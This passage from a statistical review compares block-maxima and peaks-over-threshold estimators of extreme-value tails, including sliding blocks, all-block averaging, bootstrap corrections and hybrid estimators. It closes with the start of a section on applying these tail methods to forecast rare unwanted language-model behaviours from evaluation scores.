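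Under dependence, the variance of BM stays the same and that of POT rises. In a moving-average series, where each value is a new shock plus φ times the previous shock, BM had the smaller variance at every φ and γ once T exceeded 4.98. The thesis reports an exception for autoregressive series, where POT does better at short return periods when the tail is light. This exception arises because the thesis uses θ = 1 − φ throughout, which is correct only at γ = 1. With the general value, 1 − φ^(1/γ), BM has the smaller variance at T = 10 for every φ.

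The table extends the comparison to cluster peaks for an autoregressive series with γ = 1 and φ = 0.5, so that θ = 0.5. It gives the variance of the relative error in the 100-block return level:

| Values kept from k blocks | Variance, in units of 1/k |
|---|---|
| k block maxima | 16 |
| k exceedances, with θ known | 60 |
| The k/2 peaks among those exceedances | 33 |
| 1.65k cluster peaks | 16 |
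| 3k cluster peaks | 11 |

Cunnane's break-even figure therefore still applies if one counts clusters instead of exceedances. With θ = 0.5, keeping 3k peaks means lowering the threshold until about 6k observations exceed it. The lower threshold increases the bias, which is not included in these variances.

Caires's simulation of dependent wave heights included that bias, and POT with storm peaks still usually did better than annual maxima. The recommendation to use BM for return levels holds when the analyst has only the maxima or can keep only about one independent peak per block. With a full record and several separate storms a year, POT can be better for return levels too.

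## Sliding blocks

In the invented sample of twelve numbers, BM discarded 47 because it shared a block with 52. If every boundary moved one place to the right, the complete blocks would have maxima 52, 33 and 39, and the largest value, 64, would fall in an incomplete block at the end. There is rarely a reason in the data to prefer one set of boundaries to another. The sliding-blocks method avoids the choice by taking the maximum of every window of r consecutive observations, which gives n − r + 1 maxima.

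For the twelve numbers and r = 3, the ten sliding maxima are 52, 52, 47, 21, 33, 33, 39, 39, 64 and 64. They include 47 and 33, which are not among the disjoint maxima, and 21 is now one of ten maxima instead of one of four.

The analyst then fits the distribution by ML as if all n − r + 1 maxima were independent, although they are strongly dependent because neighbouring windows share all but one observation. The information in them is closer to that in n/r independent values than in n − r + 1, so k still means n/r, the number of disjoint blocks that fit in the sample.

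### Why the fit works without independence

The simplest case is a heavy tail whose lower end is known to be zero. The block maxima then approximately follow a two-parameter Fréchet distribution, G(x) = exp{−(x/σ)^(−α)}, with α = 1/γ. The ML estimate of α solves

1/α = mean(log M) − mean(M^(−α) log M)/mean(M^(−α)),

where M stands for a block maximum and the means run over all the maxima. The estimate of σ is then mean(M^(−α))^(−1/α). The data therefore enter the fit only through three averages.

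Dependence does not change the expected value of an average. If the series is stationary, every window has the same distribution as a disjoint block, so the sliding averages have the same expected values as the disjoint ones. Windows far apart are nearly independent, so the averages also converge to these values as the series grows. The estimates are therefore consistent, although the likelihood misspecifies the joint distribution of the maxima.

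Apart from small effects at the ends of the series, the variance of the sliding average is no larger than that of the disjoint average. Disjoint blocks of length r can start at r different positions, and the sliding average is the mean of the r disjoint averages that result. These averages all have the same variance, so their mean cannot have a larger one. The more they differ from one another, the more averaging them reduces the variance.

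### Where the gain comes from

Suppose the second of two windows starts ξr observations after the first, with ξ between 0 and 1, so that they share a fraction 1 − ξ of their observations. Together they cover three stretches: one that belongs only to the first window, one that both share, and one that belongs only to the second. The first maximum is at most x and the second at most y if the first stretch stays below x, the shared stretch below the smaller of x and y, and the last stretch below y. In long blocks the three stretches are nearly independent, and a stretch of ξr observations stays below x with probability G(x)^ξ. The joint probability is therefore

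G(x)^ξ · G(min(x, y))^(1−ξ) · G(y)^ξ.

Let S = −log G(M), which follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and is small when the maximum is large. Under the joint distribution above, the values of S for the two windows have correlation (1 − ξ)/(1 + ξ). This is also the probability that the two windows have the same maximum, which happens when the largest of their (1 + ξ)r combined observations lies in the shared stretch. Windows that share half of their observations have the same maximum a third of the time.

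The variance of a sliding average, in units of 1/k, is twice the integral of the covariance over ξ from 0 to 1. For block means instead of block maxima, the correlation would equal the shared fraction 1 − ξ, and twice its integral is 1, so sliding would not reduce the variance. For S, twice the integral is 4 log 2 − 2, or 0.773, so sliding reduces the variance by 23%.

The gain is uneven across the distribution. Robert, Segers and Ferro (2008), in *A Sliding Blocks Estimator for the Extremal Index*, introduced sliding blocks as a way to estimate θ, and part of their method was to estimate the probability p that a block maximum stays below a given level. The fraction of disjoint blocks that do so has variance p(1 − p)/k. The fraction of sliding windows has variance 2[p(1 − p)/(−log p) − p²]/k. The ratio of the two variances changes with the level:

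| Share of block maxima below the level | Sliding variance divided by disjoint variance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.65 |
| 37% | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.89 |
| 90% | 0.98 |
| 99% | 0.998 |

A single observation above a very high level is the maximum of one disjoint block or of r consecutive sliding blocks of length r, wherever it falls, so it has the same weight in both methods. Sliding blocks add information about small and moderate maxima, which depend on where the block boundaries lie, but almost none about the largest. They improve extrapolation only because the smaller maxima help determine the fitted distribution.

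Robert and colleagues also proved that the disjoint fraction equals the sliding fraction plus noise that is uncorrelated with it, so no weighted average of the two has a lower variance than the sliding fraction alone. If all clusters have the same size and a block contains one cluster above the threshold on average, sliding blocks reduce the variance of their estimate of θ from 0.718θ²/k to 0.437θ²/k.

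### The result for heavy-tailed series

Bücher and Segers proved that the Fréchet ML estimates from sliding blocks are approximately normal in large samples and calculated their variances. The theorem applies to stationary series whose dependence fades fast enough, when both r and k grow. The table gives the variance of the relative error in units of 1/k for the shape and γ²/k for the scale. For return levels, it gives the variance of the relative error in units of 1/k for γ = 1, but the ratios between these variances are the same for every positive γ.

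| Quantity | Disjoint | Sliding | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.608 | 0.495 | 0.81 |
| Scale | 1.109 | 0.958 | 0.86 |
| Return level, T = 50 | 12.37 | 11.01 | 0.89 |
| Return level, T = 100 | 16.34 | 14.40 | 0.88 |
| Return level, T = 1,000 | 33.66 | 29.02 | 0.86 |
| Return level, T = 10,000 | 57.41 | 48.87 | 0.85 |

Up to about T = 500, return levels gain less from sliding blocks than either parameter does. A sample that makes the tail look too heavy also tends to make the scale look too large. Both errors raise the estimated level, and they are more strongly correlated with sliding blocks. As T grows, the error in the shape dominates and the ratio falls slowly towards 0.81. For any other quantity that depends smoothly on the two parameters, the ratio lies between 0.64 and 0.94.

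These are reductions in variance, and the length of a confidence interval depends on the square root of the variance, so at T = 100 the sliding interval is about 6% shorter than the disjoint one. This modest gain requires no additional data.

The constants do not depend on how strongly the series clusters. Clustering changes the scale of the block maxima, as the previous section showed, but that scale is estimated in the fit. When blocks are long, few clusters straddle the boundary between two stretches, so the formula for the joint distribution of overlapping maxima holds for any extremal index θ. Bücher and Segers call this surprising, because the windows overlap and the observations inside them are dependent.

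For independent data, they also showed that sliding blocks have the same bias as disjoint blocks. Sliding therefore lowers the variance at a given block size without changing the bias. The improvement at the best block size is smaller than the variance ratio suggests, because bias still limits how short the blocks can be.

### Simulations and the choice of block size

Bücher and Segers tested the theory on 3,000 simulated series of 1,000 observations for each model. Half of the models had independent observations. In the rest, each observation was the larger of a new shock and half the previous observation, which gives θ = 0.5. They used three distributions: the Fréchet, which suits BM exactly, the Pareto, which suits POT exactly, and the absolute value of a Student t variable. Block sizes ran from 2 to 50. Sliding blocks were more accurate than disjoint blocks in every case because their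 variance was lower.

They also compared both block estimators with the Hill estimator from POT, using as many exceedances as there were disjoint blocks. For independent observations, the Hill estimator had the least bias on Pareto data and the block estimators had the least on Fréchet data, with results for the t distribution in between. The comparison does not show how POT would perform with more exceedances.

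Within a single sample, the sliding estimate also changed less from one block size to the next. Going from r = 20 to r = 21 moves nearly every boundary between disjoint blocks and can replace many maxima. It adds only one observation to each sliding window, so most windows keep their maximum. This makes flat stretches easier to see for an analyst who chooses r from a plot of the estimate against block size.

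The S&P 500 return-level test described in the previous section used blocks of 62 trading days, so each ten-year window of about 2,500 returns held 40 disjoint quarters. The model was refitted every quarter because fifty years of returns are very unlikely to be stationary. When a quarter with a very large loss entered the window, the estimated shape α fell and the scale rose. With k = 40, the standard error of the shape is about 11% of its value for sliding blocks and 12% for disjoint ones. This difference would barely change the number of quarters with losses above the estimated levels, so the test supports the return-level formula but cannot show that sliding blocks are better.

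### General theorems and seasonal data

Drees and Neblung (2020), in *Asymptotics for sliding blocks estimators of rare events*, examined how far the advantage extends beyond the Fréchet fit. They studied statistics that average a function over blocks in which extremes are rare, and proved that, under mild conditions, the sliding version's limiting variance is never larger than the disjoint version's. The two can be equal, and in their main example three estimators of θ have the same limiting variance. Two count the blocks that contain an exceedance, one using disjoint blocks and the other sliding blocks, and the third counts the exceedances not followed by another within a set distance.

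This is consistent with the large gain that Robert and colleagues found for θ, because a typical block in their setting contains exceedances. Drees and Neblung assume a threshold so high that almost no block contains any, as in the bottom row of the table of levels above, where sliding hardly helps.

*Bootstrapping Estimators based on the Block Maxima Method* (Bücher and Staud, 2025) gives the more general result for block maxima. It covers averages of almost any function of the maxima, and estimators that behave like such averages in large samples. The variance with sliding blocks is again never larger than with disjoint blocks.

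Daily temperatures are roughly stationary within a summer but not over a year, so climatologists often join successive summers end to end. A sliding window may then contain the last weeks of one summer and the first weeks of the next, a case that the theorems for stationary series do not cover. Bücher and Zanger (2021), in *On the Disjoint and Sliding Block Maxima Method*, proved that the maxima of these mixed windows still approach the same GEV distribution G as the maxima of single summers. If a fraction ξ of the window comes from one summer and the rest from another, independent one, the probability that the window's maximum stays below x is approximately G(x)^ξ · G(x)^(1−ξ), which is G(x).

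The theory for probability weighted moments (PWM) covers γ below 1/2. Sliding blocks estimate the location, scale and shape with smaller variance than disjoint blocks. The bias is guaranteed to be the same for both only when the series is stationary, although it differed little in the simulations with joined seasons.

Bücher and Zanger simulated records of 10 to 100 seasons with blocks of 90 days and 5,000 repetitions. When γ was zero or negative, sliding blocks always estimated γ with lower mean squared error than disjoint blocks, and the gains were large in short records. When γ was positive, the gains were small, and disjoint blocks sometimes did better in short records. For return levels, sliding blocks did slightly better at γ = 0.2 and worse at γ = 0.4.

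The results for heavy tails are weak for two reasons. PWM averages the maxima themselves, and when γ is positive the largest few dominate these averages. Sliding adds least for these largest maxima. PWM also uses the rank of each maximum, and overlapping windows distort the ranks because they often share a maximum. Bücher and Zanger propose a corrected version that compares only windows that do not overlap. It removes most of the problem but takes much more computing.

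### Standard errors and the bootstrap

Software that fits a GEV distribution calculates standard errors as if the maxima were independent. For n = 3,000, r = 30 and γ near 0, it would report a standard error of about 0.013 for γ from the 2,971 sliding maxima. The true large-sample value is about 0.063, five times as large, so the analyst needs another way to estimate the standard error.

The variance has a formula for some fits. The Fréchet constants above are one example, and Bücher and Zanger give formulas for PWM that lead to confidence intervals for return levels. For other estimators, the variance contains an integral over the covariances of overlapping maxima, which is hard to estimate from data.

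The usual alternative is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data at random, repeats the fit on each, and uses the spread of the results to estimate the error. With k disjoint maxima, the analyst can draw k values from them with replacement. Bücher and Staud were the first to prove that this works for dependent series.

The natural way to extend the bootstrap to sliding blocks is to cut the sequence of sliding maxima into chunks, each covering j block lengths, and draw whole chunks with replacement, but this gives standard errors that are too small, even for independent data. The last windows that start in one chunk extend into the next, so neighbouring chunks are correlated. The bootstrap draws chunks independently and therefore leaves out part of the variance, about 15% for the average of S with chunks of two block lengths. Longer chunks reduce the error, but leave very few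 chunks to draw from when the sample has few blocks.

Bücher and Staud remove the overlap between chunks before resampling. They cut the original observations into chunks of jr, with j equal to 2 or 3, copy the first r − 1 observations of each chunk to its end, and take sliding maxima within each extended chunk. In the twelve-number sample with j = 2, the first chunk becomes 14, 52, 47, 8, 21, 17, 14, 52, and its six maxima are 52, 52, 47, 21, 21 and 52. Every observation lies in exactly r windows, and no window spans two chunks. The analyst draws whole chunks with replacement and refits the distribution each time. This takes little computation because a chunk typically contains only about ten different maxima.

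They proved that this circular bootstrap reproduces the error distribution of the sliding estimate if the blocks are long enough for the bias to be negligible. A window that wraps around joins observations from the two ends of a chunk, which can add a small bias in dependent series, but the effect was negligible in their simulations.

Bücher and Staud tested the corrected bootstrap on small samples, simulating between 50 and 100 blocks of 365 observations with γ from −0.2 to 0.2. They estimated the 100-year return level by fitting all three GEV parameters with ML. The sliding-block estimates had lower mean squared error than the disjoint-block estimates throughout, with smaller gains for heavier tails. But in most cases the nominal 95% confidence intervals covered the true level less than 95% of the time, for both disjoint and sliding blocks.

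To correct this, they measured how much wider the intervals had to be and fitted the rule

enlargement factor = 2.48 − 0.01k + 0.68γ.

At γ = 0, the interval has to be 1.98 times as wide for 50 blocks and 1.48 times as wide for 100. With this correction, coverage was close to 95% and the sliding intervals remained shorter. The rule applies only for T = 100, 40 to 100 blocks, and γ within the simulated range.

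In moving 40-year windows of daily rainfall at Hohenpeißenberg in Germany from 1879 to 2023, the corrected sliding intervals for the 100-year level were about a third shorter than the disjoint ones. The variance theory predicts a difference of only several per cent, so most of this gain must have another source. It may arise because drawing 40 annual maxima with replacement repeats some of them and omits others, which can make the ML fits unstable. For the average annual maximum, the two kinds of interval had almost the same width.

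Later work has begun to use the circular bootstrap for other estimators. *Extreme Value Analysis based on Blockwise Top-Two Order Statistics* (2025) applied it to a method that keeps the two largest values in each window. In 100 simulated series from one model, each with 100 blocks of 100 observations, the bootstrap errors closely resembled the true ones, but this result is not backed by a proof.

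### Comparison with POT under ML

With maximum likelihood estimation, POT had a slightly lower optimal AMSE than BM with disjoint blocks. Whether sliding blocks reverse this ranking depends on the variance s² of the three-parameter GEV fit, which the Fréchet theorem does not give.

One can calculate it if the ML estimate behaves like an average of a function of the maxima in large samples, as it does for disjoint blocks. Let q(S) be what remains of log S after subtracting its best linear prediction from S^γ. For disjoint blocks s² = γ²/E[q²], where E denotes the expected value. Sliding multiplies this by E[q²φ]/E[q²], where

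φ(S) = 2(S − 1 + e^(−S))/S².

The weight φ is close to 1 for the largest maxima, where S is near 0, and falls as the maxima get smaller. Subtracting only the mean from log S, as in the Fréchet fit, gives a ratio of 0.81, which agrees with Bücher and Segers. At γ = 0 the formulas hold as limits.

The table gives s² and then the optimal AMSE of BM as a multiple of that of POT, both with ML and ρ = −0.5:

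| | γ = −0.2 | γ = 0 | γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s², disjoint | 0.330 | 0.477 | 0.644 |
| s², sliding | 0.273 | 0.398 | 0.541 |
| AMSE relative to POT, disjoint | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| AMSE relative to POT, sliding | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Sliding lowers the variance of BM by 16% to 17% at all three values of γ and nearly closes the gap with POT. Which method has the lower AMSE depends somewhat on ρ. At γ = 0 and ρ close to −1, sliding reduces the AMSE of BM from 1.21 to 1.07 times that of POT, so POT remains slightly better. At ρ = −0.25, the ratio falls from 1.06 to just under 1.00, so BM becomes marginally better.

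In the earlier example with n = 10,000 and ρ = −0.5, sliding blocks reduce the typical error of BM at its best k from 0.099 to 0.095, compared with 0.094 for POT. An analyst who keeps the bias below a quarter of the standard error would have a standard error of 0.134 with sliding blocks and 0.133 with POT. These differences are unlikely to matter compared with the error from choosing a poor k.

Bücher and Segers proved the variance and bias results for the two-parameter Fréchet fit, and Bücher and Zanger did so for PWM with all three parameters. Bücher and Staud use the three-parameter ML fit in simulations, but their detailed proof for ML covers only the Fréchet distribution. The calculation above therefore relies on a large-sample expansion that these papers do not establish for sliding blocks. None of them compares the optimal AMSE of sliding BM with that of POT.

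POT still has the advantage if an analyst can lower the threshold without adding much bias. For heavy tails, Cunnane's break-even point of 1.645 exceedances per block rises to about 2.02 when BM uses sliding blocks. For the 100-block return level with γ = 1, POT with three independent peaks per block has a variance of about 11/k, compared with 14.4/k for sliding blocks.

Clustering can give sliding blocks a lower optimal AMSE than POT. In the autoregressive series with γ = 1 and φ = 0.5, using every exceedance triples the variance of POT, while the maxima are about as informative as those from half as many independent observations. At ρ = −0.5, tripling the variance multiplies the optimal AMSE of POT by 1.73, and halving the sample multiplies that of BM by 1.41. This difference outweighs POT's lead of 1% or 2%, as long as clustering adds no other bias to BM. Keeping only the cluster peaks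 would remove most of POT's disadvantage.

When data are independent, the order of the observations carries no information, yet shuffling them changes the sliding maxima and so the estimate. Averaging over all possible blocks of r observations, instead of only consecutive ones, would remove this dependence on order.

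## Estimators between the two methods

To keep the order of independent observations from affecting the estimate, the analyst has to average over every subset of r observations. There are C(n, r) such subsets, or 220 for the invented sample of twelve with r = 3 and more than 10^71 for n = 3,000 and r = 30. No computer could list that many, but the average over all of them has a short formula.

### The weight of each observation

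The i-th largest observation is the maximum of a subset if the other r − 1 members all come from the n − i smaller observations. This happens in C(n−i, r−1) of the C(n, r) subsets, so the i-th largest observation has weight

w_i = C(n−i, r−1)/C(n, r).

In the sample of twelve, 64 has weight 25%, 52 has 20%, 47 has 16% and 21 has 5%. With disjoint blocks, 47 had no weight and 21 had 25%.

The largest observation has weight r/n, or 1/k. Each later weight is the previous one multiplied by 1 − (r−1)/(n−i), which is close to 1 − 1/k near the top of the sample. The weights therefore fall almost exponentially, and w_i is about (1/k)e^(−i/k). Oorschot and Zhou (2020), in *All block maxima method for estimating the extreme value index*, proved that this approximation holds uniformly over the observations that matter. (Their formula for computing each weight from the previous one has n − 1 where it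 should have n.)

With n = 3,000 and r = 30, so that k = 100, the weights are:

| Rank of the observation | Its weight | Total weight of all smaller observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.38% | 36% |
| 200 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 300 | 0.05% | 4% |

POT with 100 exceedances gives 1% of the weight to each of the 100 largest values and none to the rest. Averaging over all blocks is in effect a threshold method whose weights decrease gradually with rank, and values below the 100 largest receive about 1/e of the total weight.

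This is exact for any n and r whenever an estimate depends on the data only through averages of functions of the block maxima. ML meets this condition because the log-likelihood is a sum over the maxima, so fitting a GEV distribution to all C(n, r) maxima is the same as fitting it to the sorted sample with weights w_i. PWM also meets it when written in terms of the average maxima of blocks of r, 2r and 3r observations, with separate weights for each block size. Shuffling the data many times and averaging the ML estimates is a different procedure, because an ML estimate is not a linear function of those averages.

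The exponential weights also link the two limit distributions. Oorschot and Zhou point out that the Fréchet density equals the Pareto density multiplied by e^(−H), where H is the Pareto tail probability. For the i-th largest observation, H is about (i − 1)/k. The weights therefore turn values that follow the POT limit into values that follow the BM limit, without dividing the data into blocks.

### Variance and the comparison with POT

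If N of the n observations exceed a level x, the fraction of all subsets of size r whose maximum stays below x is C(n−N, r)/C(n, r), or about e^(−N/k). This fraction depends on the data only through N, the same count that POT uses. If a block maximum stays below x with probability p, the variance of the fraction is about p²(−log p)/k, compared with p(1 − p)/k for disjoint blocks. The ratio of the first variance to the second is 0.26 at p = 10%, 0.58 at p = 37% and 0.95 at p = 90%. The gain is larger than with sliding blocks, and in both cases it comes from the smaller maxima.

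Oorschot and Zhou proved that fitting a two-parameter Fréchet distribution to all block maxima estimates a positive γ with variance 0.393γ²/k, compared with 0.608γ²/k for disjoint blocks and 0.495γ²/k for sliding blocks. They also quote γ²/k for the Hill estimator, but comparing the methods at equal k favours BM. Their theorem assumes blocks long enough for the bias to vanish.

A comparison at each method's best k has to include the bias. All three kinds of block give averages with the same expected value, so the bias formula that Bücher and Segers derived for the Fréchet fit applies to each of them in large samples. For the three-parameter GEV fit, the calculation in the previous section carries over if e^(−S) replaces the weight φ(S). At γ = 0 this gives s² = 0.336, compared with 0.477 for disjoint blocks. The table shows the resulting optimal AMSE of BM as a multiple of that of POT, with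 ML throughout:

| Blocks | Fréchet fit against Hill, ρ = −0.5 | Same, ρ near −1 | GEV fit against GP fit at γ = 0, ρ = −0.5 | Same, ρ near −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Sliding | 1.05 | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| All | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

With all blocks, BM overtakes POT by 3% to 7%. The GEV columns rely on a large-sample expansion that no one has proved for this estimator, and this small lead disappears if k is somewhat off its best value. The gain comes from the gradual weights, and an analyst can also weight exceedances directly. Csörgő and colleagues proposed weighted versions of the Hill estimator in 1985.

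Oorschot and Zhou checked their theorem on Student t data with two degrees of freedom and found variances close to 0.393γ²/k for n between 500 and 10,000. With n = 1,000, the all-block fit had the lowest mean squared error over the whole range of k. With five degrees of freedom, where ρ is −0.4, the three kinds of block gave nearly the same results. On Burr data with γ = 0.5, all blocks were clearly best at ρ = −1, but the differences were small at ρ = −0.5 and ρ = −2. None of these simulations included a POT estimator.

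In the case with two degrees of freedom, the all-block estimate also had the largest bias. Oorschot and Zhou attribute this to the weight it puts on lower observations, but that cannot be the whole reason, because disjoint blocks keep low values equally often on average. A more likely source is converting the averages to γ, which adds a further bias that depends on the averages' variance and shrinks as k grows.

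### Shuffling away the order

Ignoring the order of the observations has mixed effects when that order carries information. Oorschot and Zhou simulated heavy-tailed autoregressive series of 2,000 observations. With autoregressive coefficients of 0.5 and 0.9, the estimates from disjoint and sliding blocks deteriorated quickly as the blocks became shorter, while the all-block estimate stayed stable. The values in a short block of neighbouring observations may all come from one event, whereas a random subset usually contains values from many events.

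For the same reason, the fitted scale describes the maximum of r independent draws from F, not of r consecutive observations. Oorschot and Zhou note that all-block averaging then needs a correction for the extremal index θ to estimate a return level. BM with consecutive blocks needs the correction only for a high quantile of a single observation, which all-block averaging can estimate without it.

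Their last experiment varied the scale within the series. When the second half had a larger scale than the first, the all-block estimate was by far the best. When the scale alternated between 1 and 5 from one observation to the next, disjoint blocks did clearly better than all blocks, because every block contained the same mixture of both scales.

### Averages of other functions

The same averaging works for functions of several large values in each subset. Wager (2012), in *Subsampling Extremes*, started from the fact that the logarithm of a heavy-tailed maximum grows like γ log r. If M(r) is the average log maximum over all subsets of size r, then γ is approximately

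r[M(r) − M(r−1)].

Removing one random member from a subset of size r changes the maximum only if that member is the largest, which has probability 1/r. The log maximum then falls to the log of the second-largest value. The estimate therefore equals the log ratio of the largest value to the second largest, averaged over all subsets. That ratio is a Hill estimate from a single exceedance, so Wager's estimator is both a block maxima and a peaks-over-threshold estimator.

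Wager's estimator has variance γ²/(2k), the same as the Hill estimator with 2k exceedances. At equal variance, its bias is 0.94 times that of the Hill estimator at ρ = −0.5, the same at ρ = −1, and 1.5 times as large at ρ = −2. Wager therefore claims stability as k changes, not a lower mean squared error, as the main advantage. By his covariance formula, the estimates at k and 2k have correlation 0.94, compared with 0.71 for the Hill estimator, because the Hill estimator gives each extra exceedance full weight.

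The smooth curve makes it practical to choose k automatically. Wager's rule takes the k that minimizes the squared slope of the estimate against log k plus a penalty of γ²/(4k), with the estimate in place of γ. He tested the whole procedure on samples of 200 to 500 observations, with 4,000 repetitions, against the Hill estimator with three published rules for choosing the threshold. These are the root-mean-square errors:

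| Distribution | Wager | Hill, best of three rules | Hill, worst of three rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet, γ = 1/2 | 0.116 | 0.087 | 0.142 |
| Burr, γ = 1 | 0.334 | 0.344 | 0.442 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.119 | 0.113 | 0.145 |
| Student t, 6 degrees of freedom | 0.112 | 0.145 | 0.178 |
| Log-gamma, γ = 1 | 0.293 | 0.258 | 0.327 |

A sixth distribution, with γ = 2 and ρ = 0, gave a similar pattern to the log-gamma. The best rule for Hill varied from one distribution to another, so committing to one rule in advance would often have given worse results than Wager's estimator. Wager's rule can also fail badly, as it did on 10,000 t-distributed values with two degrees of freedom, shifted upwards by 3, where it consistently chose far too large a k. Wager recommends first removing observations that are plainly outside the tail.

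Both of these estimators require a positive γ, and both change if one adds a constant to every observation. Oorschot, Segers and Zhou (2022), in *Tail inference using extreme U-statistics*, removed these restrictions. A U-statistic is the average of one function over all subsets of a given size, and an extreme U-statistic uses only the few largest values in each subset, while r grows with n. A function that ignores shifts and changes of scale needs at least three values. Writing these as y₁ > y₂ > y₃, they chose

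log{(y₁ − y₂)² / [(y₁ − y₃)(y₂ − y₃)]}.

It is large when the top value is far above the next two, as is often the case in heavy tails. If the data follow a GP distribution, its expected value is exactly γ for any γ and any r ≥ 3.

Averaging cannot raise the variance, by the argument used for sliding blocks, with all orderings of the sample in place of the r starting positions. The size of the variance was harder to derive. Two random subsets of 100 out of 10,000 observations share one observation on average, so the usual proof, in which shared observations are rare, breaks down. Oorschot and colleagues extended it to any r that grows like a power of n between 0 and 1, and found the variance itself by simulation. They compared it with an ML fit of the GP distribution to 3k exceedances, because the function uses three values per block:

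| γ | Extreme U-statistic | GP fit by ML, 3k exceedances |
|---|---|---|
| −0.51 | 0.178 | 0.080 |
| −0.18 | 0.203 | 0.222 |
| 0.02 | 0.255 | 0.347 |
| 0.18 | 0.316 | 0.467 |
| 0.51 | 0.514 | 0.760 |

The variances are in units of 1/k. The U-statistic has the lower variance when γ is above about −0.25, but about 22% of the values it uses lie below the 3k largest, and these add bias. At γ = 0 the second-order condition gives the U-statistic's bias constant as Γ(2−ρ)·log(1−ρ)/(−ρ), where Γ is the gamma function. This is 1.08 at ρ = −0.5, compared with 0.77 for the GP fit at 3k exceedances. When each method uses its best k, the AMSE of the U-statistic is about 20% higher than that of the GP fit.

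In the simulations with n = 10,000, the lowest mean squared error of the U-statistic was close to that of the GP fit and sometimes below it. Each comparison used 100 samples, so each simulated error is uncertain by about 14%. On Burr data with ρ between −1 and −0.25, the U-statistic had the larger bias as ρ approached 0, as the constants suggest. Its curve against block size was again much smoother, but Oorschot and colleagues still call the choice of block size difficult. The estimator gives only γ, so estimating the probability of exceeding a level still requires a threshold and a scale.

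*Extreme Value Analysis based on Blockwise Top-Two Order Statistics* uses the two largest values of each block, without averaging over subsets. For independent heavy-tailed data, the joint likelihood of the two values gives a variance of about 0.358γ²/k with disjoint blocks, lower than the all-block figure. This likelihood is wrong when large values cluster. In the paired series, for example, every large value appears twice, so the two largest values in a block are usually equal. The paper proves that under clustering the uncorrected estimate does not in general converge to the true γ. In simulations, the corrected estimate usually had a lower error than all-block averaging, but all-block averaging estimated γ better in some dependent series when each method used its best block size.

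### A threshold on the block maxima

Neves and Xu combined the methods in the opposite order. Their hybrid-Hill estimator first takes the maxima of k disjoint blocks and then applies a threshold to the maxima. If M₍₁₎ ≥ M₍₂₎ ≥ … are the sorted maxima and the analyst keeps the k₀ largest, the estimate is

(1/k₀) Σ log(M₍ᵢ₎/M₍ₖ₀₊₁₎), with i from 1 to k₀.

This is the Hill formula with block maxima in place of observations, and with r = 1 it is the ordinary Hill estimator. It works only for γ above 0.

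The method does not require long blocks, because the threshold selects the extreme values, as long blocks do in BM. Far out in the tail, the maximum of r observations exceeds a level x with probability close to r·P(X > x), so its tail has the same shape as that of a single observation. The threshold also removes the smallest maxima, which fit the GEV distribution worst when blocks are short. Neves and Xu give the example of monthly rainfall, where the maxima of very dry months can spoil a GEV fit.

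They proved that the estimate has variance γ²/k₀ and that the block length affects only the bias. The Hill estimator with k₀ exceedances has the same variance, as one would expect, because the largest block maxima are mostly the largest observations. With 100 blocks of 30, about 22 of the 25 largest observations are block maxima. However, the theorem's strict conditions together require k₀ to be much smaller than the cube root of the number of blocks k, which is 4.6 for 100 blocks and 21.5 for 10,000.

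Neves and Xu's first simulation is far outside these conditions. It compared the hybrid only with their GEV fits, using the same 1,000 Pareto samples (n = 10,000, γ = 1/4) and keeping the largest 25% of the maxima at each block size. They present the result as an early sign of what the hybrid can achieve. Pareto data are the best case for POT because a Hill estimate from them has no bias at any threshold, and at r = 1 the hybrid has this advantage in full.

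Large-sample formulas show what other estimators would have achieved on the same data. For blocks of 20, the typical errors in γ are roughly:

| Estimator | Values used | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| GEV fit by ML | 500 block maxima | 0.04 |
| Hybrid-Hill | The largest 125 of these | 0.03 |
| Fréchet fit by ML | 500 block maxima | 0.012 |
| Hill | The 2,500 largest observations | 0.005 |

The hybrid beats the GEV fit mainly because it assumes the lower end of the distribution is zero, which is true of these data, while the GEV fit has to estimate a location. The Fréchet fit also assumes a lower end of zero, but it uses all 500 maxima and has less than half the hybrid's error. The ordinary Hill estimator is far better still when the full sample is available. The hybrid estimate also has a bias of about 0.017 that does not shrink as n grows, because the method keeps a fixed 25% of the maxima.

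In further simulations with n = 5,000 and blocks of 20, Neves and Xu added a correction that estimates and subtracts the bias. On Fréchet and Pareto data with γ = 1/4, the hybrid or its corrected version soon had lower bias or lower mean squared error than the GEV fit as k₀ increased. On Cauchy data, the corrected version was accurate over a wide range of k₀ but slightly less precise than the GEV fit. They described the uncorrected hybrid and the ordinary Hill estimator as roughly equal on GP data.

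Neves and Xu claim that their hybrid method unifies BM and POT. They show that, for any fixed block length, a threshold on block maxima leads to the same Pareto limit as a threshold on raw observations. But this is POT applied to maxima, much as hydrologists already apply it to storm peaks. It also discards the smaller maxima, which give BM its low variance per value. From the same k maxima, a Fréchet fit has variance 0.608γ²/k, while the hybrid has γ²/k₀, where k₀, the number of maxima above the threshold, is much smaller than k. Averaging over all blocks comes closer to unifying the two methods, because it turns a fit to block maxima into a weighted fit to the sorted sample without discarding information from the maxima. The hybrid is most useful for heavy-tailed records in which only the maxima survive and the smallest of them do not fit a GEV distribution.

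## How studies of rare language-model behaviour estimate the tail

Developers test a language model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, but after release its users send billions. Estimating the worst behaviour in use from the test scores is therefore a tail problem. Unlike a hydrologist who has only annual maxima, the analyst has every test score and could use either block maxima or peaks over threshold. The main studies that extrapolate from such scores use only the values above a threshold.

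### Ten scores and a straight line

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, set out to forecast the most dangerous query among many future ones. They scored each query by its elicitation probability q, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. In most tests q was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to compute. They then converted q to

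ψ = −log(−log q).

Probabilities of 0.000001, 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99 become scores of −2.6, −1.5, 0.4 and 4.6, so the new scale has no upper end.

These studies assume that the maxima of the score ψ approach a Gumbel distribution, so γ = 0 and the tail of individual scores is roughly exponential. The logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring above ψ then follows a straight line, c − ψ/σ. Jones and colleagues fitted this line by least squares to the ten highest scores among n evaluation queries. They then extended it to the score that one query in r exceeds, where r is the number of queries in deployment.

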